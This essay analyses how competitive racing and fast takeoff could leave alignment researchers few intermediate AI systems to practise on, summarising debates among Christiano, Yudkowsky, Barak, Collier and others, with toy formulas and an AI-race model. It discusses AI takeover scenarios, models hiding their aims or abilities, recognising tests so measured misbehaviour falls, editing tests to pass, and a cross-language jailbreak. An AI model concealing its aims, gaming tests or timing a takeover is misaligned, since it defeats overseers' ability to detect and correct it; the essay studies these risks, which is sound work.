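# Racing and fast takeoff as two reasons for having few weaker AI systems to learn from

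## Learning from weaker systems, and two reasons there may be few of them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with not doing so. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that last condition. A system may behave well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because good behaviour earned reward in training while someone was checking. The two cases can look identical for as long as the checking continues.

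Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They improve their models with better algorithms, better data and more compute, which is the hardware and computing time used to train AI, run it and do experiments. Forecasters have named some of the levels of ability that models pass through as they improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for an AI that can take over AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI for one that can automate all white-collar work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). A capability band is the range of ability between two stated levels.

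As AI systems become more capable, there may be one whose failure nobody could undo. Many alignment researchers worry most about an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described one to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. In his description, recorded in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. Intermediate systems are trained systems slightly less capable than the one whose failure could not be undone. They resemble that dangerous system more closely than anything else does, and people can still switch them off.

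### The hope of practice

Practice here means finding, studying and fixing alignment failures in intermediate systems before stronger ones exist. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever automatic tests pass, and the model learns to edit the tests so that they pass. Someone notices, and the company loses an afternoon's work.

Researchers then study the failure. They check whether the model cheats only on hard tasks, whether it admits the cheating when asked, and whether the habit spreads to other kinds of work. They choose a fix, such as an automatic grader that reads the code as well as the test results, and the company uses it to train its next model. That model is more capable and may find a way around the grader, which would give the researchers a harder example to study. After several rounds, they may have a method that has kept working through several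 increases in ability. They test it once more on the strongest system whose failure people could still repair. The company waits until after this test to train a system whose failure would be irreparable.

Learning from weaker systems only works if somebody trains systems at intermediate levels of capability, researchers have time with each of them, and the company is willing to wait for the results. The lessons also have to carry over to stronger systems, and whether they do is a separate dispute.

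Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) to arrive suddenly and lethally, thinks developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. He often infers that nobody can learn about alignment from failures before then. In a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts the premise but rejects the inference. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to work with, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet. He also thinks practice is indispensable, because no current plan has a particularly high chance of working "without a lot of iteration and modification".

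In the same reply, Christiano warns that AI differs from most engineering, where developers have to fix failures because the product does not work otherwise. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will compel them to stop and solve it. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one. Developers could therefore have the chance to practise on weaker systems and not take it.

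At least one frontier developer's plans rest on something like this hope. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumes that the safest way to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) is to start soon and move gradually through the levels of capability.

### The slightly worse version comes first

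The classic argument for expecting intermediate systems comes from Christiano (2018). *Takeoff speeds* argues that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. Christiano adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both premises hold, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed.

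Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check, so he defined it as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so in a slow takeoff the economy would spend several years growing about six times as fast as today before it grew fast enough to double in one year.

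The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond, while a sudden one requires researchers to prepare all of alignment theory in advance, with no trial and error. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that the speed also affects who does the research. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will show up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies will assign large numbers of ordinary engineers to work on them. If it is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did beforehand, and most of the research will be done by the few people who were already worried.

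Yudkowsky rejects the idea that weaker systems will lead smoothly up to powerful AI. He argues that a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, not a larger version of one that could not. In his favourite example, from evolution, the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential, whereas AI companies select for usefulness all the time and will pick up such gains as they appear. The essay concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right, because it is a single case and evolution was selecting for something different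 from what AI companies select for.

A more practical objection is that a capable AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its abilities, which would mislead the researchers studying it. Christiano thinks training works against this, because developers constantly reward models for impressive results and so select against any that hold back. His reply addresses hidden abilities better than hidden aims, since a model can do impressive work whatever its aims are.

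Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting fast progress is self-improvement. Once AI is better than people at designing AI, he argues, the past pace of progress is no longer a guide. Christiano repeats his 2018 argument that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up progress. This is a strong reply to the claim that progress will jump suddenly, but it settles very little about timing, because it holds even if the weaker AI exists for only three weeks before the stronger one.

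### Slow by the economy, fast by the calendar

People have used "slow takeoff" for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days; AI Impacts lists his definitions alongside Christiano's. A report published by the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff speed by the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

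Christiano's 2018 definition compares growth in one period with growth in another, so a takeoff can count as slow and still be over quickly. In a toy economy, total output is the sum of human output, which grows at its usual rate, and AI output, which starts at a little over 1% of human output and triples every year. After four years AI output equals human output, and the total has doubled. In the fifth year AI output triples again, and the total doubles in that one year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, yet AI output went from a third of human output to three times human output in the last two years. Economic output is a crude measure of ability, but the example shows that a takeoff defined as slow can still take little calendar time.

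Continuous progress does not by itself give people time to learn from weaker systems. If abilities rise without any jump, a system exists at every level for some moment, but perhaps only as a half-trained stage of a larger training run that nobody pauses to examine. The opportunity for practice depends on how much calendar time the takeoff lasts. By this measure, a takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years.

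At the time of his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own economic definition, about a one-in-three chance. In his reply he wrote that AI was more likely to take years than decades to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, with "a real chance that it's months". He has since become more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if development does not slow. World output has not come close to doubling in four years so far, so if superintelligence did come that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by the test he proposed in 2018.

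### Rivals close behind

Developers may hurry through the intermediate levels because stopping would let someone else get ahead. A developer's lead is how long it could stop before its nearest rival caught up. If studying a failure properly takes six months and the lead is two months, the developer must choose between finishing the study and staying ahead. Competitive pressure, or racing, is the part of a developer's haste that would disappear if no rival could overtake it. The wish for revenue or new medicines would remain. Theft can erase a lead that looks comfortable. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, relays Christiano's worry that foreign adversaries could steal models and methods from poorly secured companies, which would make slowing down harder even after a company had found its systems dangerous. Gradual progress may increase competition. The Astral Codex Ten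 essay expects a slow takeoff to involve ordinary political and economic competition among many actors, and a sudden one to leave whoever has the first AI in control.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The months could also disappear without a race. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. Better AI does this work better, which yields still better AI in a feedback loop. If this loop greatly accelerated AI progress through better algorithms and data, without more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Christiano now names this automation of research as his main worry for the very short term (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On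 Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The evaluation group METR has looked for the effect inside Anthropic. Its central estimate, reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

Informed people still disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The loop may also take away less practice than the shorter time suggests. Christiano argued in his reply to Yudkowsky that AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research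 too. More work would then get done each month, provided researchers could trust the AI doing it and somebody assigned it to alignment.

### If the race slowed

What would help seems to depend on whether racing or fast takeoff does more to leave researchers with few intermediate systems to learn from. If developers hurry because of one another, an agreement among companies or governments to go slower would remove the reason for hurrying, and researchers would have more months at each level of capability and more models to examine along the way. If the feedback loop carries AI through the same levels in a few months, a developer with no rivals could pass through them just as quickly, and slowing the race may help very little.

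This inference treats racing and fast takeoff as separable, but they may affect each other. A loop in which AI improves its successors runs on chips and electricity that people can withdraw. Deliberately holding back the growth of capabilities, by one developer or several together, is called capability restraint. A company with competitors two months behind may be unable to do this without losing its lead. An agreement to slow down could also let unused chips and ideas accumulate, and this overhang might allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the agreement ended. How separable the two causes are therefore depends largely on what a developer with no close competitors would do on discovering that its AI had begun to improve its successors very quickly.

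## What is lost when capability levels go by too quickly

Racing and fast takeoff can both leave researchers with too little practice on weaker AI systems, though what they lack may differ between the two. People who worry about either usually say there will be too little time. They could mean that few months pass between one level of capability and the next, that companies train few systems along the way, that nobody does much research on those systems, or that people outside the company never get to examine them. One of these can happen without the others, and a policy that fixes one may do nothing for the rest.

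### Time, systems, effort and access

Write C for capability on some numerical scale, and v(C) for how fast the best system's capability is growing when it reaches C. The calendar time that progress takes to cross a band from C₀ to C₁ is

T = ∫ dC / v(C), from C₀ to C₁.

The integral amounts to cutting the band into thin slices, dividing the width of each slice by the speed there, and adding up the results. If the speed is constant, T is the width of the band divided by the speed.

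When the speed changes within the band, the slower stretches take up most of the time. Suppose progress crosses the lower half of a 14-point band at 14 points a year and the upper half at 42. The lower half takes six months and the upper half takes two, for a total of eight months. (Dividing 14 by the average of the two speeds wrongly gives six.) Most of the months lost to an accelerating feedback loop come from the top of the band, where systems are most like the dangerous one. A month there is probably worth more than a month lower down, so the fall in T understates the loss.

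The number of distinct systems in the band is

N = (C₁ − C₀) / g,

where g is the gain in capability from one system to its successor. At a steady speed, the gain equals the speed multiplied by the interval between systems, so N is also T divided by that interval. The gain matters in its own right, because it is the distance a lesson has to carry. A fix that researchers tested on one system has to go on working in another that is g points stronger.

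Ten lightly modified versions of one model probably share most of its flaws, so for this purpose they are closer to one distinct system than to ten. Two models that rival companies trained separately to about the same level are two distinct systems, but the formula counts only one because it tracks only the frontier. A crowded field could therefore give researchers more systems to compare at each level but less time with each system.

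Let e(C) be the alignment work that people and AI systems together do each month while the frontier is at C. The total work over the band is ∫ e(C)/v(C) dC. If the speed of progress and the monthly work both double, the total stays the same.

Outsiders' access is harder to put into a formula. These outsiders include university researchers, government testing bodies and ordinary customers, who find failures that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a company keeps each new system to itself for d months and trains a successor after Δ months. Outsiders then have Δ − d months with the system while it is still the most capable one, or none if d is larger than Δ. The kind of access also matters, since someone who can only send a model questions will learn less than someone who can train it further or look at its internals.

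### A 14-point band

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a trend that the newest models have since exceeded. The example below uses that rate. Its other numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how wide the band just below irreversible failure is or where it lies on the index.

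Suppose a band is 14 points wide and a new frontier system appears every three months. At the trend speed, crossing the band takes 12 months and four systems fall within it, each 3.5 points better than the one before. Now suppose progress triples to 42 points a year.

| | Interval between systems | Time in the band | Gain per system | Systems in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend speed | 3 months | 12 months | 3.5 points | 4 |
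| Triple speed, same interval | 3 months | 4 months | 10.5 points | 1 or 2 |
| Triple speed, shorter interval | 1 month | 4 months | 3.5 points | 4 |

With the interval between systems unchanged, the formula gives one and a third systems. In practice, two systems fall within the band if the first arrives during the band's first month, and otherwise only one does. Researchers still have three months with each system, but what they learn has to apply across a capability gap three times as large.

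If the interval between systems shrinks to a month, the steps are as small as before and there are again four systems, but the company has less time to learn from each one. A failure that takes six weeks to diagnose will still be unexplained when the company trains the next model, which may well inherit it. Outsiders have even less time. If the company keeps each system to itself for two months, then at the trend speed outsiders have a month with each one before its successor appears. With monthly systems, the newest one they can study is always two behind the company's latest.

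A single number for capability also hides differences between abilities. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the discussion under it, he objects to treating takeover as one event. He points out that an AI would need several abilities, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, which are likely to develop at different stages. It would also need the inclination to act covertly against its instructions. Each of these could have its own band, and AI might pass through one in weeks and another over years. The index measures benchmark performance, so at best it would show an average of them.

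### Hard cases

A developer far ahead of everybody else, whose AI does no research, could make its next training run 14 points better than the last because someone there has a new idea. A commenter in an online discussion of the same book describes how this might happen. A company builds a data centre with a million chips, but the language models it trains there fall short of superintelligence, and progress slows for a year or more. Some years later, somebody works out the algorithm of the human neocortex and runs it on chips that are already in place.

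In this scenario, progress crosses the whole band at once, so T is zero and there are no systems between the old one and the new one. The developer loses the chance to practice on intermediate systems, even though it has no rivals and there is no feedback loop. Racing and fast takeoff are therefore not the only ways to lose these systems, and preventing both would not guarantee that there are any. But the developer skips the intermediate levels only if it builds the most capable system first. It could recover some of the practice by using the new idea with far less compute to train deliberately weaker versions, and studying those before it builds the full-sized one. This would delay the full-sized system by months, which a developer with no rivals could accept.

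A different problem arises when a company trains a system, uses it internally for a year and never releases it. The company's own researchers have time to study the system, so the only loss is outside access, but that loss can be serious. Barak expects failures that researchers miss in the laboratory to show up in real use well before they are large enough to kill everyone. This is much less likely if only a few thousand employees ever use the model. He regards a future with no competition and only internal use as risky. Competition can therefore help people learn from weaker systems in one respect, because a company that has to sell its models has to let other people try them.

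Secrecy also makes progress look more sudden to outsiders than it was. If a company trains four systems, each slightly more capable than the one before, and releases only the fourth, its staff see gradual progress, but everyone else sees a jump, including any government that wanted to respond.

The hardest case is a feedback loop that shortens the band while AI researchers increase the work done each month, because counting only months can then show a heavy loss even when just as much work gets done. Suppose 100 people study alignment throughout the 12-month band, for a total of 1,200 researcher-months, and a feedback loop cuts the band to four months. If AI help triples each person's output, the total is still equivalent to 1,200 researcher-months. If it raises output by half, the total falls to 600, and if it raises output tenfold, the total rises to 4,000.

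Some of the work can't be sped up, though. Certain failures appear only after a model has been in use for weeks, and a government that needs two months to agree on a rule will still need two months if research speeds up. More importantly, AI-produced research only counts towards practice if people have grounds to rely on it. If a hundred researchers receive ten times as many results, they may still be able to check only as many as before. So e(C) should include only work that somebody can check or has good reason to trust, which may make the tenfold figure much smaller. A fast loop therefore certainly reduces time, usually reduces access, and may reduce or increase effort, depending on how well AI does alignment research compared with capabilities research.

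### Whether lessons carry over

The value of these opportunities to learn from weaker systems depends on whether the lessons still hold for stronger ones. The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is most useful on this question. The book is by Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, gives the most careful version of their argument about testing.

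Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into two periods, Before and After. Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, some AI or group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could never test. An AI has little reason to attempt a takeover Before, because it sees no realistic chance of success, but After it does see one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of your town to see whether he would make a safe dictator of your country. The townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

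Yudkowsky and Soares see a limit to what researchers can learn by fooling a weaker AI into thinking that it could take over and then watching what it does. They argue that an AI dim enough to be fooled this way is not the one that matters, because being told you have a weapon is different from having built one that you understand in every detail. Researchers would have to rely on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more capable to apply what they learn to the dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newton's mechanics, which passed almost every test for two centuries but would still have given wrong results for a payload travelling near the speed of light. The only hints of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

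*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* is also pessimistic about warning signs. It tells the story of OceanGate, which took paying passengers down to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics of the carbon-fibre hull that these would give warning. In January 2018 its director of marine operations told management that monitoring was not enough, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

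Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory that explains which readings indicate danger. But people in the industry understood the danger and wrote to OceanGate about it in 2018. The company had years of dives, a set of readings and good advice, and it continued anyway. This looks more like the people in charge refusing a lesson than a lesson failing to carry over, and that refusal is the institutional problem Christiano worries about.

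*More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 book review, disputes the claim that humanity gets only one try. She says the claim assumes, without stating it, that today's systems differ so much from superintelligence that studying them can teach nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks developers will have more than one try. In her view, the claim therefore requires a radical discontinuity, which the book hardly defends. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there.

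Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the number of tries has nothing to do with how relevant the earlier work is. He imagines astronomers spotting an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, and a miss would kill everyone. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a great deal about flying them, all of which is relevant, but they still get only one attempt. Present alignment research is likewise useful but, he fears, insufficient. Harms grants that a long, slow period with AI that is not yet very dangerous would help, and that failures on weaker systems would teach people something. But he says these would be failures at a related and probably easier task. An AI that tries to take over and fails gives nobody experience with one strong enough to succeed.

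Collier then agreed that "FOOM" was too extreme a word for the runaway self-improvement she said the book relied on, but she kept her point about discontinuity. She argues that whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as the AI, so there is no particular level of intelligence at which takeover becomes possible. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover scenarios would need many rounds of slow physical experiments. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs surpass human experts but still could not overthrow everybody by themselves, and she thinks a lot depends on how people and other AIs respond during that period. She does not say these responses will be enough, but she objects that the book sets out to show that every attempt must fail and shows at most that attempts might fail. In the same thread, a commenter who appears to be Harms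 concedes that the book does not prove its conclusion with certainty.

Harms is right that there is only one try at the final test, because nobody can learn from a failure that nobody survives, however smoothly AI capabilities grew beforehand. But Collier's argument requires only that years of work on similar systems improve the odds of that one try, and Harms more or less agrees that they would. They still disagree about how much the odds would improve, which depends on how similar the last safe system is to the first dangerous one.

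Gradual progress may also require developers to pass more than one dangerous test. Another commenter on Barak's post describes a repeated game that people can lose only once. Developers align one superintelligence, a smarter one arrives the next year, and their earlier success will not save them if they fail to align the new one. If each of four successive systems had a 95% chance of going well, independently of the rest, the chance that all four did would be about 81%. Extra systems give developers practice while failures are still recoverable, but after that point each one adds another risk of catastrophe, unless the systems already aligned make the next one safer.

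### Failures that hide

Barak thinks the similarity will be close. He pictures a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. In the analogy, Bob would serve as the actual mayor of a town and then govern a province before anyone considered him for the country. A model that wanted to betray people would have to hide this perfectly at every stage while making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds unlikely. He expects a series of increasingly large failures, and if the story ends badly, he thinks it will be because people had many chances to get it right and failed each time.

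Barak's critics reply that gradual growth in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. One of them imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the chance reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days. The company could try to trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. If the trick worked, researchers would have a real attempt to study, but the attempt would have an 18% chance of succeeding. Barak objects that the example assumes a single AI that cares about nothing except escape. He argues that with many copies in use at several companies, people might detect some of them even if every copy correctly calculated whether to try to escape.

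Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to Barak, mostly agrees that people will be able to study AIs that hide their intentions, but lists reasons the research could still go badly. Being studied goes against such AIs' goals. A software intelligence explosion might leave researchers extremely rushed. Capable systems are expensive, so there may be few distinct ones to study, and the findings may not transfer.

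He also gives a pessimistic example in which AIs above some level X can reliably hide their aims, and AIs can take over at a higher level Y. Researchers could study AIs that try to hide their aims only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. If X lay halfway up the 14-point band, then at the trend speed researchers would have only six of the 12 months and two of the four systems from which to learn much about this kind of failure. At triple speed, with the interval between systems unchanged, they would have two months and at most one system. Worse, the AIs that people catch below X may be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding their aims.

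A co-author of Barak's on a paper about such scheming adds that the measured rate of misbehaviour may look reassuring while this happens. As models get better at recognising tests, and companies train them directly against the misbehaviour they observe, the observed rate will fall towards zero whether or not the underlying problem has gone. If so, having more systems in the band would make researchers more confident without adding to what they know.

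Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that progress will be fairly continuous but doubts that it will provide the right kind of lesson. He would be reassured if he expected an AI to scheme against its own company, seize a data centre and cause more trouble before people shut it down, and expected this to happen several times before any AI could succeed. Developers would then have chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength. He thinks progress will be too fast for this to happen. His argument is the clearest link in the debate between carry-over and speed, because the most informative failures may occur in a narrow stretch near the top of the band of capability levels, which fast progress is most likely to skip.

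The evidence from existing models is mixed. A defender of the book, replying to Collier, quotes its account of how companies trained early chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users could still get round the training in the same kind of model by asking in Portuguese. The defender thinks a more capable AI might similarly outgrow a safeguard by starting to think in concepts that the safeguard doesn't cover. Collier answers that developers have mostly fixed the failures they set out to fix. She cites Sydney, the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. Such overtly hostile behaviour had become extremely rare by 2025. She thinks companies could also fix models' habit of cheating on tests but were not making it a priority.

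In each of these examples, people could observe a model, correct it and observe it again. The examples are good evidence that practice works on visible failures, but they provide little evidence about failures that a model has reason to conceal.

### Insufficient, or worthless

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has debated this with MIRI's defenders. He thinks MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argues that people would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help with one slightly above, and continue upwards, so they would not have to align a superintelligence unaided.

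MIRI's side replies with an analogy in which a president says his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is large enough to take the capital. What the president learned about the general while he was too weak to try may no longer apply. MIRI's side also expects very little from AI assistants. They argue that an AI too limited to notice that its own aims diverge from people's is probably too limited to solve alignment, and may confidently lead researchers in the wrong direction. They consider present research insufficient, though not irrelevant.

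MacAskill replies that it is hard to be sure of "insufficient". The claim has to cover all the work anyone will do before the critical system, including work by AI close to human level and work done in whatever extra time people manage to gain. Buck Shlegeris makes much the same criticism in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the view that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But by the time somebody builds it, people may have had powerful AI for a while and have far more experience of models that do harmful things nobody intended. To justify its title, the book also has to show that none of these differences matters, and Shlegeris finds almost no argument for this in it. A December 2025 review in Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions Yudkowsky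 and Soares have not settled.

This criticism shows that we can't be certain practice on weaker systems will be insufficient, but such practice may still be worth little. It could be insufficient in two ways. Researchers might get too few rounds of practice, such as four when they need ten, in which case every additional system helps. Or the decisive failures might never appear in weaker systems, in which case no number of rounds would be enough.

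In that second situation, losing practice to racing or fast takeoff would not matter much. Developers who spent 12 months in the band and worked with four systems would be no better prepared for the first dangerous one than developers who spent four months there and worked with one. Extra months could still be valuable for other reasons. Theorists might use them to develop the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing, and governments might use them to agree that nobody should build the dangerous system. The months would be just as useful for those purposes if companies trained no new systems during them.

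## How competition shortens the time spent at each level

Competitive pressure accounts for only the part of a company's haste that would disappear if no rival could ever catch up and its customers, investors and beliefs about danger stayed the same. Any haste that remained would come from ambition or demand.

Suppose a company with no competitors needs six months to study each model properly but trains a new one every three, because each upgrade raises its sales. It loses half the study time it needs, but not because of racing, so an agreement between companies to slow down couldn't restore that time. If a rival then appears and the company cuts the interval to two months, racing accounts for one of the four missing months and the wish for profit for the other three. Customers can add to the profit motive by buying more of a better model, or to the competitive pressure by being ready to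 leave for a rival's.

Nobody can remove a real company's rivals to test whether it would slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, spoke to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 and strongly rejected the common view that developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, developers could still feel much of the same hurry without rivals.

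### How a hurried company saves time

The simplest way for developers to save time is to start the next training run before researchers have finished studying the last model, which leaves researchers less time with each system. Competition doesn't always shorten that time. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments.

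A company can also make each new model a bigger advance on the last. If it planned to double its training compute with every model but quadruples it in response to a rival's announcement, it never trains the model in between. When each doubling adds about the same amount of capability, this halves the number of systems in a band and doubles the capability gap between each system and the next, so lessons from one system have to apply to a much more capable one. The calendar time spent in the band might hardly change, since the larger run takes longer to prepare.

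Moving staff and compute from safety to capabilities mostly reduces safety effort, and may speed a company up only slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will cause this shift and also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months when each lab puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so moving the whole 5% to capability research would end the takeoff about two weeks sooner. A company a few days behind its rival might still do this, even though its safety researchers would lose all their dedicated compute.

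A company that fears imitation may delay releases, publish less about its methods and refuse to let outside researchers examine a model's internals. But a company competing for customers may also release a small upgrade every few weeks, which gives outsiders more systems to study, with smaller steps between them. Lightly modified models, though, add less to what outsiders can learn than models that rivals train from scratch. Competition therefore tends to reduce the time and effort spent studying each system, but it can increase the number of systems.

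### What a lead can buy

A developer's lead limits how much practice it can do without falling behind. The same gap in capability gives it less time when its rival is moving faster. Each pause also uses up part of the lead, leaving less for later systems. Suppose a company is two months ahead, otherwise moves at the same speed as its rival, and wants to pause for three weeks with each of four systems. The rival catches up during the third pause, so the company has no lead left when it reaches the fourth and most dangerous system.

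A company that cares mainly about safety may be just as reluctant to fall behind as one that cares about money. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compares developers to racers crossing a minefield where one mine could endanger them all. A careful racer who slows down lets a careless one go in front, and may die when the careless one steps on a mine. So cautious developers have to move fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause the disaster themselves. Karnofsky thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra effort. On a year-long project, a leader two months ahead could do the extra work and still be in front, but the companies behind it have no such lead.

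### How far rivals will cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

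Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes when µ is large, but skimping on safety can decide the race when µ is small.

Safety, s, can represent the time spent practising before the winner trains the dangerous system, with s = 1 meaning 12 months and s = ½ meaning six. Capability is then a head start, and each month of practice uses up a month of it. With µ = 2, head starts range from 0 to 24 months. This interpretation assumes that each month of practice removes the same amount of risk, which is doubtful because the first few weeks may catch the easiest failures and the last few weeks the most important ones.

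If two teams have e = 1 and everyone knows that one is four months ahead, the leader practises for exactly four months, and the chance of disaster is two in three. If the leader practised for five months, the other team could win by practising for less than one. The other team would take that gamble, even with less than a one-in-twelve chance of success, because it sees no value in the leader's success.

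With e = ½, the same leader can practise for eight months. To overtake it, the other team would have to practise for less than four, which gives at best a one-in-three chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a two-in-three chance of a success worth ½, which is just as good. In general, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead, so lower enmity allows more practice for each month of lead until that maximum is reached.

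If each team knows only its own head start x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. With two teams and e = 1, each practises for half its head start. If teams don't know even their own head starts, they all choose s = µ/(en), which in this case just reaches the full 12 months. Cutting a month would raise a team's chance of winning by 1/24, but the team would also lose 1/12 of its chance of success in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

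The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s for the winning team. With µ = 2, the formulas give these results for the winner's average practice and the chance of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any head start | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 12 months, 0% | 8 months, 33% | 7 months, 42% |
| Two teams, e = ½ | 12 months, 0% | 9.8 months, 19% | 9.3 months, 23% |
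| Five teams, e = 1 | 4.8 months, 60% | 4 months, 67% | 3.9 months, 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own head starts and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no head starts, not even their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its practice sharply, while a team that knows no head starts acts on its average prospects. When enmity and µ are both low, making every head start public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, but it is still less safe than no team knowing any.

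### Letting rivals respond to each other

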